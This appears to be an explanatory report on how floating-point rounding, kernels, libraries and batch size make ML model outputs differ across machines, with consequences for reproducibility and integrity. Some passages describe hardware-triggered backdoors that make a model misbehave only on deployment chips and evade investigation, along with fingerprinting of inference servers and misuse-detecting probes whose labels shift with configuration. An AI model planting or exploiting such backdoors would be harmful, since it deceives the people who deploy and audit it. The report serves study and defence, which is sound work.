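# How machine learning outputs depend on the hardware and software that compute them: reproducibility, information leakage and integrity

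## Why one model can give different outputs on different machines

A trained machine learning model is a long list of numbers, and running it means doing arithmetic with those numbers and an input. The same model and input often give different outputs on two servers with different chips, or with the same chip and different software, even when both servers work correctly. The outputs usually differ only in the last digits, but occasionally the difference is large enough to change a word in a chatbot's reply or the label that a classifier puts on an image. These differences arise because computers round fractions to store them, and different machines add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounded result.

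In this report, the *execution environment* is everything that affects the computation other than the model and its input: the chip, the mathematical libraries, the compiler, the serving software, the number format and the batch (the group of requests that a server processes together). A *numerical deviation* is a difference, caused by rounding or by a different algorithm, between two results of the same mathematical computation.

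### What running a model involves

Training sets the numbers inside a model, called weights, which then stay fixed. Running the model is called inference. Software turns the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. Each number that comes out is a sum of products, with each incoming number multiplied by its own weight.

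The last layer produces scores called logits. An image classifier has one logit per class, and a language model has one per token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The models in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) have vocabularies of 32,000 to 152,000 tokens. In TinyLlama, the small model used most in that paper, each logit is a sum of 2,048 products, so the last layer alone adds up about 65 million products to predict a single token.

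A classifier outputs the class with the highest logit. A language model can likewise choose the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding or temperature zero. The software then appends that token to the text and runs the whole model again to choose the next one. Many chatbots instead draw each token at random, with better odds for higher logits. Greedy decoding removes that randomness, which makes the machine's effect on the output easier to see. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities and keeps their order. If the highest logit is 1 above the second highest, the top option is about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up, and if it is 5 above, about 150 times as probable.

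### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) defines such a number as a whole number of at most *p* binary digits times a power of two. The 32-bit format FP32 has *p* = 24. Most language models run in the 16-bit formats FP16, with *p* = 11, and BF16, with *p* = 8. BF16 has fewer digits so that it can keep the wide range of FP32, which suits training.

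A computer has to round any value that falls between two floating-point numbers to one of them. The distance from one floating-point number to the next is the *unit in the last place*, or ULP, and it doubles at every power of two. BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart just above 1 but 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of 1.00012, which stays distinct from 1 in FP32 but is rounded to 1 in both 16-bit formats.

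| Format | Binary digits | One ULP just above 1 | 1.00012 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 0.00000012 | 1.00012004 |
| FP16 | 11 | 0.00098 | 1 |
| BF16 | 8 | 0.0078 | 1 |

A single operation introduces little error. IEEE-754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic since 1985, requires an addition or multiplication to return the exact result, correctly rounded. When rounding to the nearest number, one addition is therefore off by at most half a unit in the last place (ULP). The matrix units on AI chips follow the standard less strictly, and their documentation is poor. Rounding errors can accumulate over a series of additions because each addition starts from the rounded result of the one before.

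In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) show that the order of operations can change a result, using a toy arithmetic that keeps one significant decimal digit. Whole numbers up to 10 are exact, and larger ones are rounded to the nearest multiple of ten. If 7 + 4 − 5 is computed from the left, 7 + 4 gives 11, which rounds to 10, and 10 − 5 gives 5. If 4 − 5 is computed first, it gives −1, and 7 − 1 gives 6, the correct answer. Both calculations follow the rules, but the first loses a digit when 11 is rounded to 10.

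Addition of ordinary numbers is associative, meaning that (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but floating-point addition is not. Yuan and colleagues also give a real example in BF16, the sum 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is a little more than half a ULP at 1, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added, so the total is 1. In FP32 both orders give the same bits for this sum, but the order changes the result for some other sums.

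The number of possible totals grows quickly with the number of terms. A short program in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) takes four numbers from one ten-billionth to 1, together with their negatives, and adds all eight 10,000 times, in a random order each time. The exact sum is zero, but the program produces 102 different totals, all tiny.

Two machines may add the same numbers in different orders, mostly for speed. A modern chip performs many additions at once by cutting a long sum into pieces, adding up each piece separately and then combining the partial sums. The best way to cut the sum depends on the chip, the software and the size of the job. There is no official order, and a programmer who wants the fastest result has no reason to prefer the order another chip uses.

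### One set of weights, many functions

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an easily repeated example of two chips returning different results for the same calculation. Each entry of a 100-by-100 matrix is 0.01, so the squares of the entries should add up to 1 (10,000 × 0.0001). When the sum is computed as a matrix multiplication in FP32, Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip returns 0.99999994, while its successor, the H100, returns 0.99999905.

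FP32 numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the A100's result is 1 ULP below the exact answer and the H100's is 16 ULPs below it. The newer chip's larger error does not mean it is a worse chip, since 16 ULPs here is still less than one part in a million. Möller and colleagues attribute the difference to kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. The two chips run different kernels for this multiplication, which group the terms differently.

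A model is usually described as a single function f that takes an input x and returns a list of logits. Because the logits also depend on the hardware h, Möller and colleagues write f(x; h). The same weights therefore give a family of nearly identical functions, one for each h. The final answer, F(x; h), is the class or token with the highest logit, and F(x; h₁) and F(x; h₂) are not guaranteed to be the same. Möller and colleagues use h only for Nvidia chips, because they wanted to keep software differences out of their experiments, but h can also stand for the whole execution environment, which is more useful when the model runs on a server.

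### When a deviation changes the answer

Two machines usually give the same answer because the small differences between their logits rarely erase the leading candidate's lead. Suppose the leader is ahead of a rival by a gap g on machine A, and every logit is slightly different on machine B. If both candidates' logits rise by the same amount, the gap doesn't change. If the gap shrinks by Δ, the lead on machine B is g − Δ, so the rival overtakes only if Δ is larger than g. If Δ equals g, the candidates tie and the software breaks the tie by a convention, often by choosing the candidate with the lower index. The rival is nearly always the runner-up, though in principle any candidate can overtake the leader if its logit moves far enough.

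A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two leading logits are exactly equal. Far from this boundary, small deviations between machines don't change the predicted label. Slides for the 2023 paper by Schlögl and colleagues show this with two pictures of clothing. An image classifier labels the first picture "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. The second picture, found by a deliberate search, gets "Shirt" at 0.50000011 on the Intel processors and "Coat" at 0.49999996 on the AMD. The deviations are minute in both cases, but the second picture is so close to the boundary that a minute deviation changes its label.

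In a starker example, from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three serving systems whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, a yes/no question. The correct answer is no, since England won the tournament unbeaten. The systems differ in their chip, their inference engine (the software that schedules requests and calls the kernels) and their attention backend (the code for the step that relates each token to earlier ones). Decoding is greedy on all three, so the last column follows from the probabilities.

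| Inference engine | Attention backend | Chip | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Lead of "Yes" in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 0.3775 | 0.6224 | −0.5 |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0 |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.5622 | 0.4378 | +0.25 |

In the top row, "No" leads by 0.5. In the bottom row, the gap has shifted by 0.75, so "Yes" leads by 0.25. The middle row is a tie, so the output depends on the tie-breaking convention. Wimbauer and colleagues report that only one of the three systems produces a different token from the others. The last two rows share a chip and an attention backend, and changing the inference engine was enough to turn the tie into a lead for "Yes".

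If "Yes" had started with a large lead, say 5.9, the same shift of 0.75 against it would have lowered its probability from 0.997 to 0.994, and a user would have seen no change.

The shift of 0.75 looks large next to the 15 ULPs that separated the two chips on the matrix sum because the model runs in BF16, where a logit between 16 and 32 can only move in steps of 0.125, and because the deviations of many layers have accumulated by the time the scores come out. The coarse steps are presumably also why the leads in the table are round numbers. Yuan and colleagues found a similar swap in the middle of a longer answer. In one run the next token was "know", at 49.75 percent against 43.91 for "have", a lead of 0.125 in logits. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" had 46.64.

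Du and colleagues checked directly that the gap between the top two tokens matters more than the amount of rounding error. They ran 100 mathematics questions through TinyLlama twice on the same hardware, once in BF16 and once in FP16, and the two outputs diverged for 59 questions. At the point of divergence, the median gap was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the gap was exactly zero. In comparable answers that did not diverge, the median was about 5.9. Rounding error built up similarly through the model's 22 layers in both groups, so its size did not distinguish them.

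Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens at 2.6 million points in the output of three language models. The median gap was wide, between 4 and 19 depending on the model, but about 1 percent of positions were within 0.1 of a tie. Moving from one Nvidia chip to another in ordinary BF16 shifts the gap by a median of 0.063, which is well inside that range. Below 0.1, the share of positions that could flip is roughly proportional to the size of the shift, so shifts a tenth as large cause about a tenth as many flips. Cooper and colleagues conclude that no level of precision is safe unless the results are exactly equal. That seems right for the range they measured, although at some point flips become too rare for most users to care.

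One percent would be a minor problem for an image classifier, which makes one choice per picture, and in 2023 Schlögl and colleagues could reasonably write that deviations rarely change the label of a natural input. A long answer from a language model involves thousands of choices, and any of them can be a near-tie that two machines resolve differently. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so after the first difference the machines are working on different text.

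### Deterministic and consistent

People who call a model's output "not reproducible" often don't say whether it varies on one platform or between platforms. Schlögl and colleagues call inference *deterministic* if the same model and input always give the same output on a given platform, and *consistent* if they give the same output on all platforms. Consistency is the stricter requirement, and it fails more often.

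When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one graphics chip, all the results were identical to the last bit. Many people believe that chips which do thousands of operations at once must be slightly random, because they add whichever result finishes first. Some kernels do work this way, but a language model doesn't normally need them to produce text. A platform can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still give different results from another platform.

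Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, tested whether a Mac could stand in for a small Qualcomm board of the sort a drone might carry. They ran the same model files on both machines, with matched prompts and settings, on 1,999 multiple-choice questions about drone missions. One model gave different answers on the two machines to 56 questions, and the other to 224, about one in nine. Most of these differences did not show up in the accuracy scores. The second model got 79 questions right only on the Mac and 59 right only on the board, so its overall score differed by just one percentage point.

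To check whether the disagreements were random noise, Michelson and colleagues ran 20 of the changed questions for each model three more times on each machine. Every disagreement recurred every time. Each machine was deterministic, but the two were inconsistent with each other. (Their paper calls each machine's result "consistent", meaning repeatable.) They did not trace the disagreements to a particular kernel or rounding step. The two machines had different software as well as different chips, so h changed in several ways at once.

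A user can send the same prompt twice to a hosted language model at temperature zero and get two different replies, because the user controls x but not h. Even if the chip and software stay the same, the number of other requests in the batch can change, and with many kernels the batch size affects the order of addition. The server is still deterministic from the operator's side, because the same full set of requests would give the same results again.

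To compare many machines at once, Schlögl and colleagues sort platforms into *equivalence classes*. Two platforms are in the same class if they produce bit-identical outputs for a given model and input. Inference is consistent if every platform falls into one class, but in their survey of 75 platforms, a single model and input produced up to 26 classes. The three systems that answered the football question form three classes, even though two of them gave the same answer.

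Two machines that give identical outputs for one model and input may differ on another. Möller and colleagues compared an ordinary A100 with the same chip behind software that splits it into virtual parts. The outputs were bit-for-bit identical on one image model but could differ on two others.

### The general claim

Wimbauer and colleagues write that "machine learning outputs are closely tied to their execution environment" and that ignoring this link risks information leakage and integrity violations.

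Their own experiments cover three fairly small language models on Nvidia chips, which is a narrow base for a claim about machine learning in general. Other work covers more types of model and hardware. The 2023 survey by Schlögl and colleagues was about image classifiers, most of them on ordinary processors. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) examines AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules and ranks its predictions. It compares results across Google's TPUs, graphics chips and ordinary processors, with weights, inputs and random seeds all fixed, and describes a mechanism similar to the one behind near-tied tokens. All of these systems use floating-point arithmetic, so the effect is probably not limited to one type of model. Its size varies a great deal with the number format and with how many choices an output contains.

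If the output f(x; h) depends on the hardware and software h, it carries some information about h. Someone who can only send prompts and read replies may therefore be able to work out what a service is running. Wimbauer and colleagues identified the inference engine, the attention backend and the chip from text alone. An attacker who knows the engine can look up its published security holes, and a customer can use the same technique to check that a provider really runs the hardware it charges for. The technique can't distinguish between machines in the same equivalence class, because their outputs are identical.

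An integrity violation occurs when a model's output is not the one that the people relying on it had reason to expect. It can be accidental, as with the drone questions, or deliberate. Möller and colleagues describe a company that develops on small devices and deploys on large accelerators. An attacker who can tamper with the model before deployment places a chosen input so close to the decision boundary that the model gives different outputs on the two kinds of chip. When the company's engineers later investigate the wrong answer on their development machines, the model gives the right one.

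## Where the numerical differences come from

The 2023 paper by Schlögl and colleagues is still the most detailed survey of causes. It is now dated, since its image classifiers ran in version 2.5 of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. But they traced the deviations to single layers and groups of instructions, and several of the causes they found have close counterparts in the servers that run chatbots today.

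The experiment ran three pictures through each of three classifiers, which had between 59,000 and 25 million weights. Of the 75 platforms, 64 used a CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, and 11 used a GPU, the type of graphics chip that now does most AI computation. Most of the machines were rented from Google and Amazon, and all ran the same software so that only the hardware differed.

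The CPU platforms fell into 3 to 16 equivalence classes, depending on the model and picture, and the GPUs into another 8 to 10. The largest counts, 16 and 10, add up to the 26 classes mentioned earlier. No CPU changed its output from one run to the next, but GPU outputs varied between runs in 39 of 99 cases (11 GPUs times nine pairs of model and picture). The V100's output varied on all nine pairs and the GTX 1650's on none.

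The paper reports that every GPU had a unique output that identified it, but the full results in the supplement by Schlögl and colleagues contain exceptions. On the smallest model, the GTX 980 gave the same output as the M60, and the RTX 2070 gave the same output as the T4. Every GPU model had its own output on only five of the nine pairs, all with the two larger classifiers. The most frequent outputs of the two T4s in the survey, one at Amazon and one at Google, matched throughout.

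### Vector instructions and core counts on CPUs

A CPU core can work on several numbers at once with a vector, or SIMD, instruction. A 256-bit register holds eight FP32 numbers, and a 512-bit register holds sixteen. Code that adds up a long list eight numbers at a time typically keeps eight running totals and adds them together at the end. The first total collects terms 1, 9, 17 and so on, and the second collects terms 2, 10, 18 and so on. With sixteen running totals, the first collects terms 1, 17, 33 and so on. The code adds the same terms in different groups, so the intermediate sums round differently.

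To test this, Schlögl and colleagues ran the middle-sized classifier on every type of two-core machine that Google offered with an Intel or AMD processor. The results divided the machines into five classes. The researchers then compared these classes with the 169 feature flags that indicate what the processors support. The flags that split the machines in the same way were mostly for vector instructions. For example, Intel processors with 512-bit vectors gave different results from earlier Intel generations.

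The split between Intel's Haswell generation and the two older ones may have another cause. Schlögl and colleagues describe the group of flags that distinguishes Haswell as 256-bit vector support, but their supplement shows that the group also includes fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. The older processors already had an earlier set of 256-bit floating-point instructions, so the single rounding may well cause the split. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the flags always occur together.

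The number of cores also affects the output, because each core adds up its own share of the numbers before the program combines the sums. On the middle-sized classifier, cloud machines with the same AMD processor but 2, 4, 8 and 16 cores gave four different outputs.

Using more cores also removed some of the differences between processors. There were five classes at two cores and three at sixteen. Schlögl and colleagues explain that each core's share of the work eventually becomes too small to fill the widest vectors, so newer chips use the same narrower instructions as older chips.

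### Convolution algorithms that GPUs pick by timing

An image classifier does most of its arithmetic in convolutions. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. There are several ways to compute this:

- A direct loop goes through the positions one by one.
- Matrix multiplication methods arrange the patches of pixels as one large matrix and multiply it by the weights.
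- Winograd's method first adds and subtracts neighbouring inputs so that it needs fewer multiplications. Two neighbouring outputs of a three-weight filter take four multiplications instead of six.
- Fourier methods transform the picture and the filter into frequencies, multiply them point by point and transform the result back.

All of these methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic. But the Winograd and Fourier methods round at extra stages, so their results deviate because the calculation is different, as well as the order of addition.

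No convolution algorithm is fastest for every layer, so TensorFlow chose one for each convolutional layer by timing them. Just before the first run, it filled a buffer with random data, ran each available algorithm once on a problem of the right size, and kept the fastest. Two GPUs can easily end up using different algorithms for the same layer. The GTX 1650 and the RTX 2070 used the same algorithms for the first 15 convolutions. At the 16th, they used two variants of matrix multiplication, whose results happened to be identical to the last bit. For the final three, the GTX 1650 switched to Winograd's method, and the results differed from there on.

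Even a single GPU can produce different outputs from the same model and input. Schlögl and colleagues ran one picture through one model 33 times on a P100, in a new session each time, and saw six different sequences of algorithms and four distinct outputs. Each candidate algorithm was timed only once, so a little traffic on the connection to memory could change which one was selected. The number of distinct outputs could also change when the same GPU was in a different host machine.

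Schlögl and colleagues found no randomness in the arithmetic itself. They ruled out race conditions, in which the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. Once they controlled for the causes they had found, every output was repeatable.

PyTorch, the framework on which much language model software is built, still has an option to choose convolution algorithms by timing them. Its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that noise in the timings can lead it to choose different algorithms on later runs, "even on the same machine". Turning the option off keeps the choice the same between runs, but may make the program slower.

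Schlögl and colleagues also followed the deviations from layer to layer. The first convolution already gave different results on different CPUs, but later layers could remove deviations as well as add them. Many classifiers use a function called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and so removes any differences between negative values. At one early ReLU layer, 95 percent of the values differed between at least two platforms before the function and 38 percent after it. One convolutional layer also made the results of two groups of platforms identical. Platforms that agree in the middle of a model can still differ at the end, because a later layer can split them again.

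### Linear algebra libraries

Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch leave most matrix multiplication to a library written for the processor in use. Nearly all of these libraries follow BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), a specification dating from 1979 that defines the inputs and outputs but not the order of the steps. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* that BLAS allows any algorithm whose results are "close enough to the usual algorithms" in a standard textbook.

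Library developers use that freedom to suit the hardware. They cut the matrices into blocks that fit the processor's cache, its small fast memory, and multiply the blocks with kernels made for its vector instructions. On one Intel Xeon processor, the OpenBLAS library uses blocks of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers. A library with smaller blocks groups the terms of the same sum differently. Möller, Pirch and colleagues compared six libraries and found deviations even between libraries on the same CPU. An attacker can exploit these deviations, as a later section explains.

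Results can also vary within a single library. Intel's Math Kernel Library detects the processor at run time and runs code written for that generation. According to Intel's *Obtaining Numerically Reproducible Results* (2025), the order of operations also depends on the number of threads and on how arrays are aligned in memory. Alignment matters because code often processes a few numbers one at a time before it starts on full vectors, and where the array starts in memory determines which numbers those are. For these reasons, Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* warns that the same call with the same inputs may give slightly different results from run to run.

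That seems to conflict with the 2023 survey, in which no CPU output varied. But TensorFlow used a different library, Eigen, in that survey, and Schlögl and colleagues found that its choices on CPUs depend only on the hardware. They also kept the load on their machines constant.

*cuBLAS* (2026), the manual for NVIDIA's BLAS library, guarantees that a given version of the library produces the same bits on every run, on any GPU with the same architecture and number of cores. The guarantee doesn't hold across versions. It also doesn't hold when a program runs several streams of work at once, because the library may then use different implementations to increase overall throughput.

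There is no such guarantee between GPU generations. Cooper and colleagues note that libraries like cuBLAS choose among many kernels based on the chip's architecture and the shape of the matrices, so two architectures may get different kernels.

### Attention

Language models rarely use convolution. Their characteristic operation is attention, which lets each token draw on the ones before it. The model computes a score for every earlier token, turns the scores into proportions with the softmax function, and takes a weighted sum of the lists of numbers it has stored for those tokens, using the proportions as weights. In a long conversation this sum has thousands of terms, and programmers have found several fast ways to compute it.

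PyTorch includes four implementations and selects one at run time. Each adds in a different order, so PyTorch doesn't guarantee that their results agree to the last bit. All four are deterministic when a model is only producing text, but three are not during training, at least by default, because the step that computes the corrections to the weights uses faster methods that don't add in a fixed order.

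The order of additions can change even within a single implementation. An inference engine caches the numbers it computed for earlier tokens, and some attention kernels process the cached tokens separately from the new ones. Thinking Machines gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, the cached tokens take three blocks (the last only half full) and the new ones take two, for a total of five. If all 128 tokens arrive together, they fill exactly four blocks, so the partial sums differ even though the text is identical. The result can therefore depend on whether the engine processed a prompt all at once or in portions, which the user doesn't control.

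### Compilers

A programmer writes a model as a series of small operations, such as multiplying, adding and normalising. Running them one at a time is slow because each operation has to read its input from memory and write its result back. A compiler can replace a group of operations with a single kernel, which engineers call fusion. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes how PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, records the model's operations as a graph, then fuses and reschedules them and generates code for the particular hardware.

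Fusion can change a result by removing rounding steps. Suppose a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice in BF16, as two separate operations. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078, so both additions round back to 1. A fused kernel may hold the intermediate result in FP32, reach 1.006, and round only at the end, to 1.0078. In this case the fused result is closer to the exact sum.

Compiler writers can avoid this with extra work. *Libtt* (2026), which presents a compiler for Tenstorrent's AI processors, reports that several of its fused kernels reproduce every rounding step and match the separate operations bit for bit. Schlögl and colleagues' survey does not cover this source of differences because they had TensorFlow's comparable compiler switched off.

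### Number formats and matrix units

A number format with more digits does not always give fewer distinct outputs. Schlögl and colleagues converted their medium-sized classifier to three formats and ran it on 14 CPU platforms. FP16 gave 3 distinct outputs, FP32 gave 9, and the 64-bit format gave 4. Coarse rounding can hide small disagreements because nearby values round to the same number. In the 64-bit format, the converted weights left the extra digits empty, so sums had more digits available before rounding lost anything. These counts don't measure how far apart the outputs are. A disagreement that survives in a 16-bit format is at least one coarse step wide, so such formats can still be the worst for a language model with near-tied tokens.

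A chip doesn't always use the number format that the programmer asks for. Nvidia GPUs since 2020 can speed up FP32 multiplication with a format called TF32, which keeps only the first 10 bits after the leading digit of each input. PyTorch uses TF32 by default for convolutions but not for matrix multiplications, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026). On AMD's MI300, the TF32 hardware rounds down as it accumulates, which gives results a slight negative bias that Nvidia's chips don't have.

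NVIDIA also offers the reverse, in which the library emulates a precise format with several less precise numbers. One method for emulating the 64-bit format needs extra memory. If the library can't get that memory, it uses ordinary 64-bit arithmetic instead, so whether two runs agree can depend on how much memory was free.

Nvidia GPUs do most of this work in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products in one step. Researchers have fed chosen numbers into these circuits to work out how they round, and *Hawkeye* (2026) did this for the Ampere generation. Ampere's tensor cores multiply with extra precision, line the products up in groups, cut off the digits that don't fit, and then convert the total to the output format.

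*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) covers eleven GPUs. On the V100, two products that looked identical gave different results, 2.25 and about 2.25000024. The chip apparently adds some products before shifting their digits into standard position, and those products keep one extra bit. Such details change from one generation to the next, so two GPUs can give different results even when they run the same kernel with the same order of blocks.

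### How a split reduction works

Adding many numbers to get one is called a reduction, and matrix multiplication consists of many reductions. When a language model is writing answers, the server feeds in one new token per request at each step, so the input matrix has one row for each request in the batch. A typical layer might turn the 4,096 numbers in each row into another 4,096, each of which is a sum of 4,096 products.

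The simplest way to divide this work among the cores of a GPU is to cut the *output* into square tiles, say 128 by 128, and give each tile to one core, which computes every sum in it from beginning to end. With 512 requests there are 4 × 32 = 128 tiles, nearly enough to occupy the 132 cores of an H100. With only 32 requests there are 32 tiles, and 100 cores are idle.

A split reduction, or split-K (K being the usual letter for the length of the sums), puts the idle cores to work:

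1. The kernel cuts each sum of 4,096 products into four stretches of 1,024.
2. Four cores share each tile. Each core adds up its own stretch and stores a partial sum.
3. When all four have finished, the kernel adds the four partial sums in a fixed order.

Now 128 cores are busy, but the additions in every sum are grouped differently. A small example of the effect starts with 100 and adds 0.4 seven times, in decimal arithmetic with three significant digits. The exact total is 102.8.

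| Pieces | Partial sums | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100 |
| 2 | 100 and 1.6 | 102 |
| 4 | 100, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 | 103 |

In one long sum, each 0.4 is lost to rounding when it is added to the 100. When the sum is split into two pieces, four of the 0.4s are first added together to make 1.6, which is large enough to change the rounded result. Real kernels usually accumulate in FP32, so the differences are far smaller, but they arise in the same way.

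Steps 1 to 3 contain nothing random, but the number of pieces depends on the shapes of the matrices, and one dimension of the input matrix is the batch size.

The same incentive exists in attention. While a model is generating text, each request has only one new token but may have a very long list of earlier ones, so kernels divide the list among cores. If 1,000 earlier tokens are split into four pieces, each core processes 250. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) shows the code for such a kernel, which calculates the number of pieces from the batch size, up to a maximum of 64.

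### Splitting a model over several GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU, and smaller ones run faster on several. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2026) reviews the usual ways of dividing the work. If each GPU holds a full copy of the model and takes some of the requests, the only effect is a change in batch size. If each GPU holds different layers, it passes its output to the next GPU and the result stays the same.

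Tensor parallelism, which divides the weight matrices inside a layer among GPUs, can cause numerical differences. Some matrices are divided by output, which is harmless because each GPU computes complete sums for its share of the results. Others are divided along the sums themselves. With four GPUs and sums of 4,096 products, each GPU adds up 1,024 of the products in each sum, and then the GPUs combine their partial sums over the network in an operation called all-reduce. This is a split reduction spread over several chips. It usually happens twice per layer, at the end of the attention step and at the end of the feed-forward step that follows. Zhang and colleagues ran the same mathematics problems on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs and got different outputs from all four set-ups.

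Depending on the type of all-reduce, results can differ within a platform as well as between platforms, even though the number of GPUs is normally fixed while a server is running. In ring all-reduce, the GPUs pass partial sums around a circle. The software cuts the data into portions, and each portion starts at a different GPU, so the order of addition depends on a number's position in the data. Adding requests to the batch moves the boundaries between portions. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists ring all-reduce as dependent on both the batch size and a request's position in the batch. Tree-shaped versions, with the right settings, depend on neither.

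### Why the same server gives different answers

In September 2025 Horace He, writing for the AI company Thinking Machines, argued against the common view that random thread timing causes language models' replies to vary at temperature zero.

Timing matters in some kernels. If 100 cores each hold one number and have to add it to the same total, they can use an *atomic add*, which guarantees that every number is counted but not in what order. Horace He explains how language models avoid this. When there are 500 sums to do, each core can compute whole sums by itself. When there are too few sums to occupy every core, a split reduction can divide a sum of 100 numbers into five groups of 20, add up each group separately, and then add the five partial sums in a fixed order. Programmers have widely adopted such methods because they barely slow the computation, and the computation that produces a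 token typically contains no atomic adds.

The batch is what changes from run to run. To show the effect in a short test on a GPU, Horace He multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, and then multiplied only the first row by that same matrix. Mathematically, the first row of the result should be the same both times, but the two versions differed by up to 1,669. The difference is so large because the test adds terms of up to a million that almost cancel out, which exposes the rounding errors. Each version gave the same result every time he repeated it.

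Batch size also affects which instructions a kernel uses. Tensor cores have separate instructions for larger and smaller blocks, which may add numbers in different orders. Small batches favour the smaller blocks because they would leave most of a large block unused. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores. Normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers by their overall size, also contains a sum, and kernels split it when there are too few tokens to keep the whole GPU busy. According to Gond and colleagues, the default normalisation kernels in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference engines, depend on batch size, and so does matrix multiplication in cuBLAS. One common attention kernel does not if splitting is turned off.

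The batch size depends on the server's load, which is unpredictable, so the replies look random to users. This can also happen on hardware other than GPUs, and Horace He expects it in services that run on CPUs or Google's TPUs.

Other researchers mostly agree about the atomic adds. Bao and colleagues call them uncommon in the computation that produces text, and Gond and colleagues write that language model kernels don't use them there. Zhang and colleagues describe split-K differently, writing that the order of the partial sums varies with how threads are scheduled. That can be true of a kernel that combines its pieces with atomic adds, but not of cuBLAS, which NVIDIA says sums the pieces deterministically.

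The best evidence that batch size is the main cause is that the variation in Thinking Machines' own test disappeared with batch-invariant kernels, which a later section discusses. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) repeat the explanation, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) relies on it, treating batch size as the factor that produces variation on a single GPU. These works build on the explanation more than they test it against alternatives.

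Changing load is a convincing explanation for varying outputs on one server with fixed hardware and software. Horace He also gives it as the main reason why nearly all public language model services vary. That is plausible but harder to establish, because a large service may send the same prompt to different types of chip, or update its software between two requests, and a user would see the same variation.

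New kernels can bring the problem back, and AI systems now write many of them. Bao and colleagues examined 131 published kernels written by AI agents. Batch size was relevant to 83 of these, and 19 of the 83 gave results that depended on it. The usual tests for such kernels measure speed and check whether the output is close to a reference, and a kernel can do well on both while the last digits of its output change with batch size.

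The table lists the levels roughly from the hardware up. "Between runs" means that the same request can get different results on one machine with unchanged hardware and software.

| Level | What varies | Differences it causes |
|---|---|---|
| CPU instructions | Width of the vectors; one rounding or two in a multiply-add | Between platforms |
| CPU cores and threads | How many shares a sum is cut into | Between platforms; also between runs if the number of threads changes |
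| GPU matrix units | Grouping and cutting off of digits inside the chip | Between platforms |
| Convolution algorithm | The method, where software picks it by timing | Both |
| Linear algebra library | Kernel and block size | Mostly between platforms; between runs with concurrent streams (cuBLAS) or shifted arrays (Intel) |
| Attention implementation | Order of the sum; how the engine portions out the text | Both |
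| Compiler | Which operations it fuses, and so where rounding happens | Between platforms |
| Number format | How many digits survive each step | Between platforms; rarely between runs, if emulation runs short of memory |
| Several GPUs | Number of partial sums and the order of combining them | Between platforms; also between runs with ring all-reduce |
| Batch size | Kernel, matrix instruction and number of pieces | Both |

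## How often answers change, and what this does to reproducibility

All the causes in the table above change the last digits of a model's scores, but they change the answer only when the top scores are nearly tied. A long reply contains many more of these near-ties than a single label does.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, compared the labels given by classifiers with the tokens chosen by the language models they read. The classifiers were activation probes, which are small and label text using a language model's internal values (its activations). Some companies use them to watch for misuse because they take little compute to run. Khatri trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, some to sort film reviews into positive and negative and others to sort text messages into spam and not spam. Khatri trained each probe on a model running in one configuration,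 then tested it on the same model at other batch sizes (4, 8 and 16) and in other number formats (BF16, FP16 and FP32).

In BF16, changing the batch size flipped 0.14 percent of the probes' classifications of prompts. It changed the first token of the model's reply in 2.1 percent of cases, 15 times as often, although both were computed from the same internal values. The probes had only two possible outputs, and most texts clearly belonged to one class or the other.

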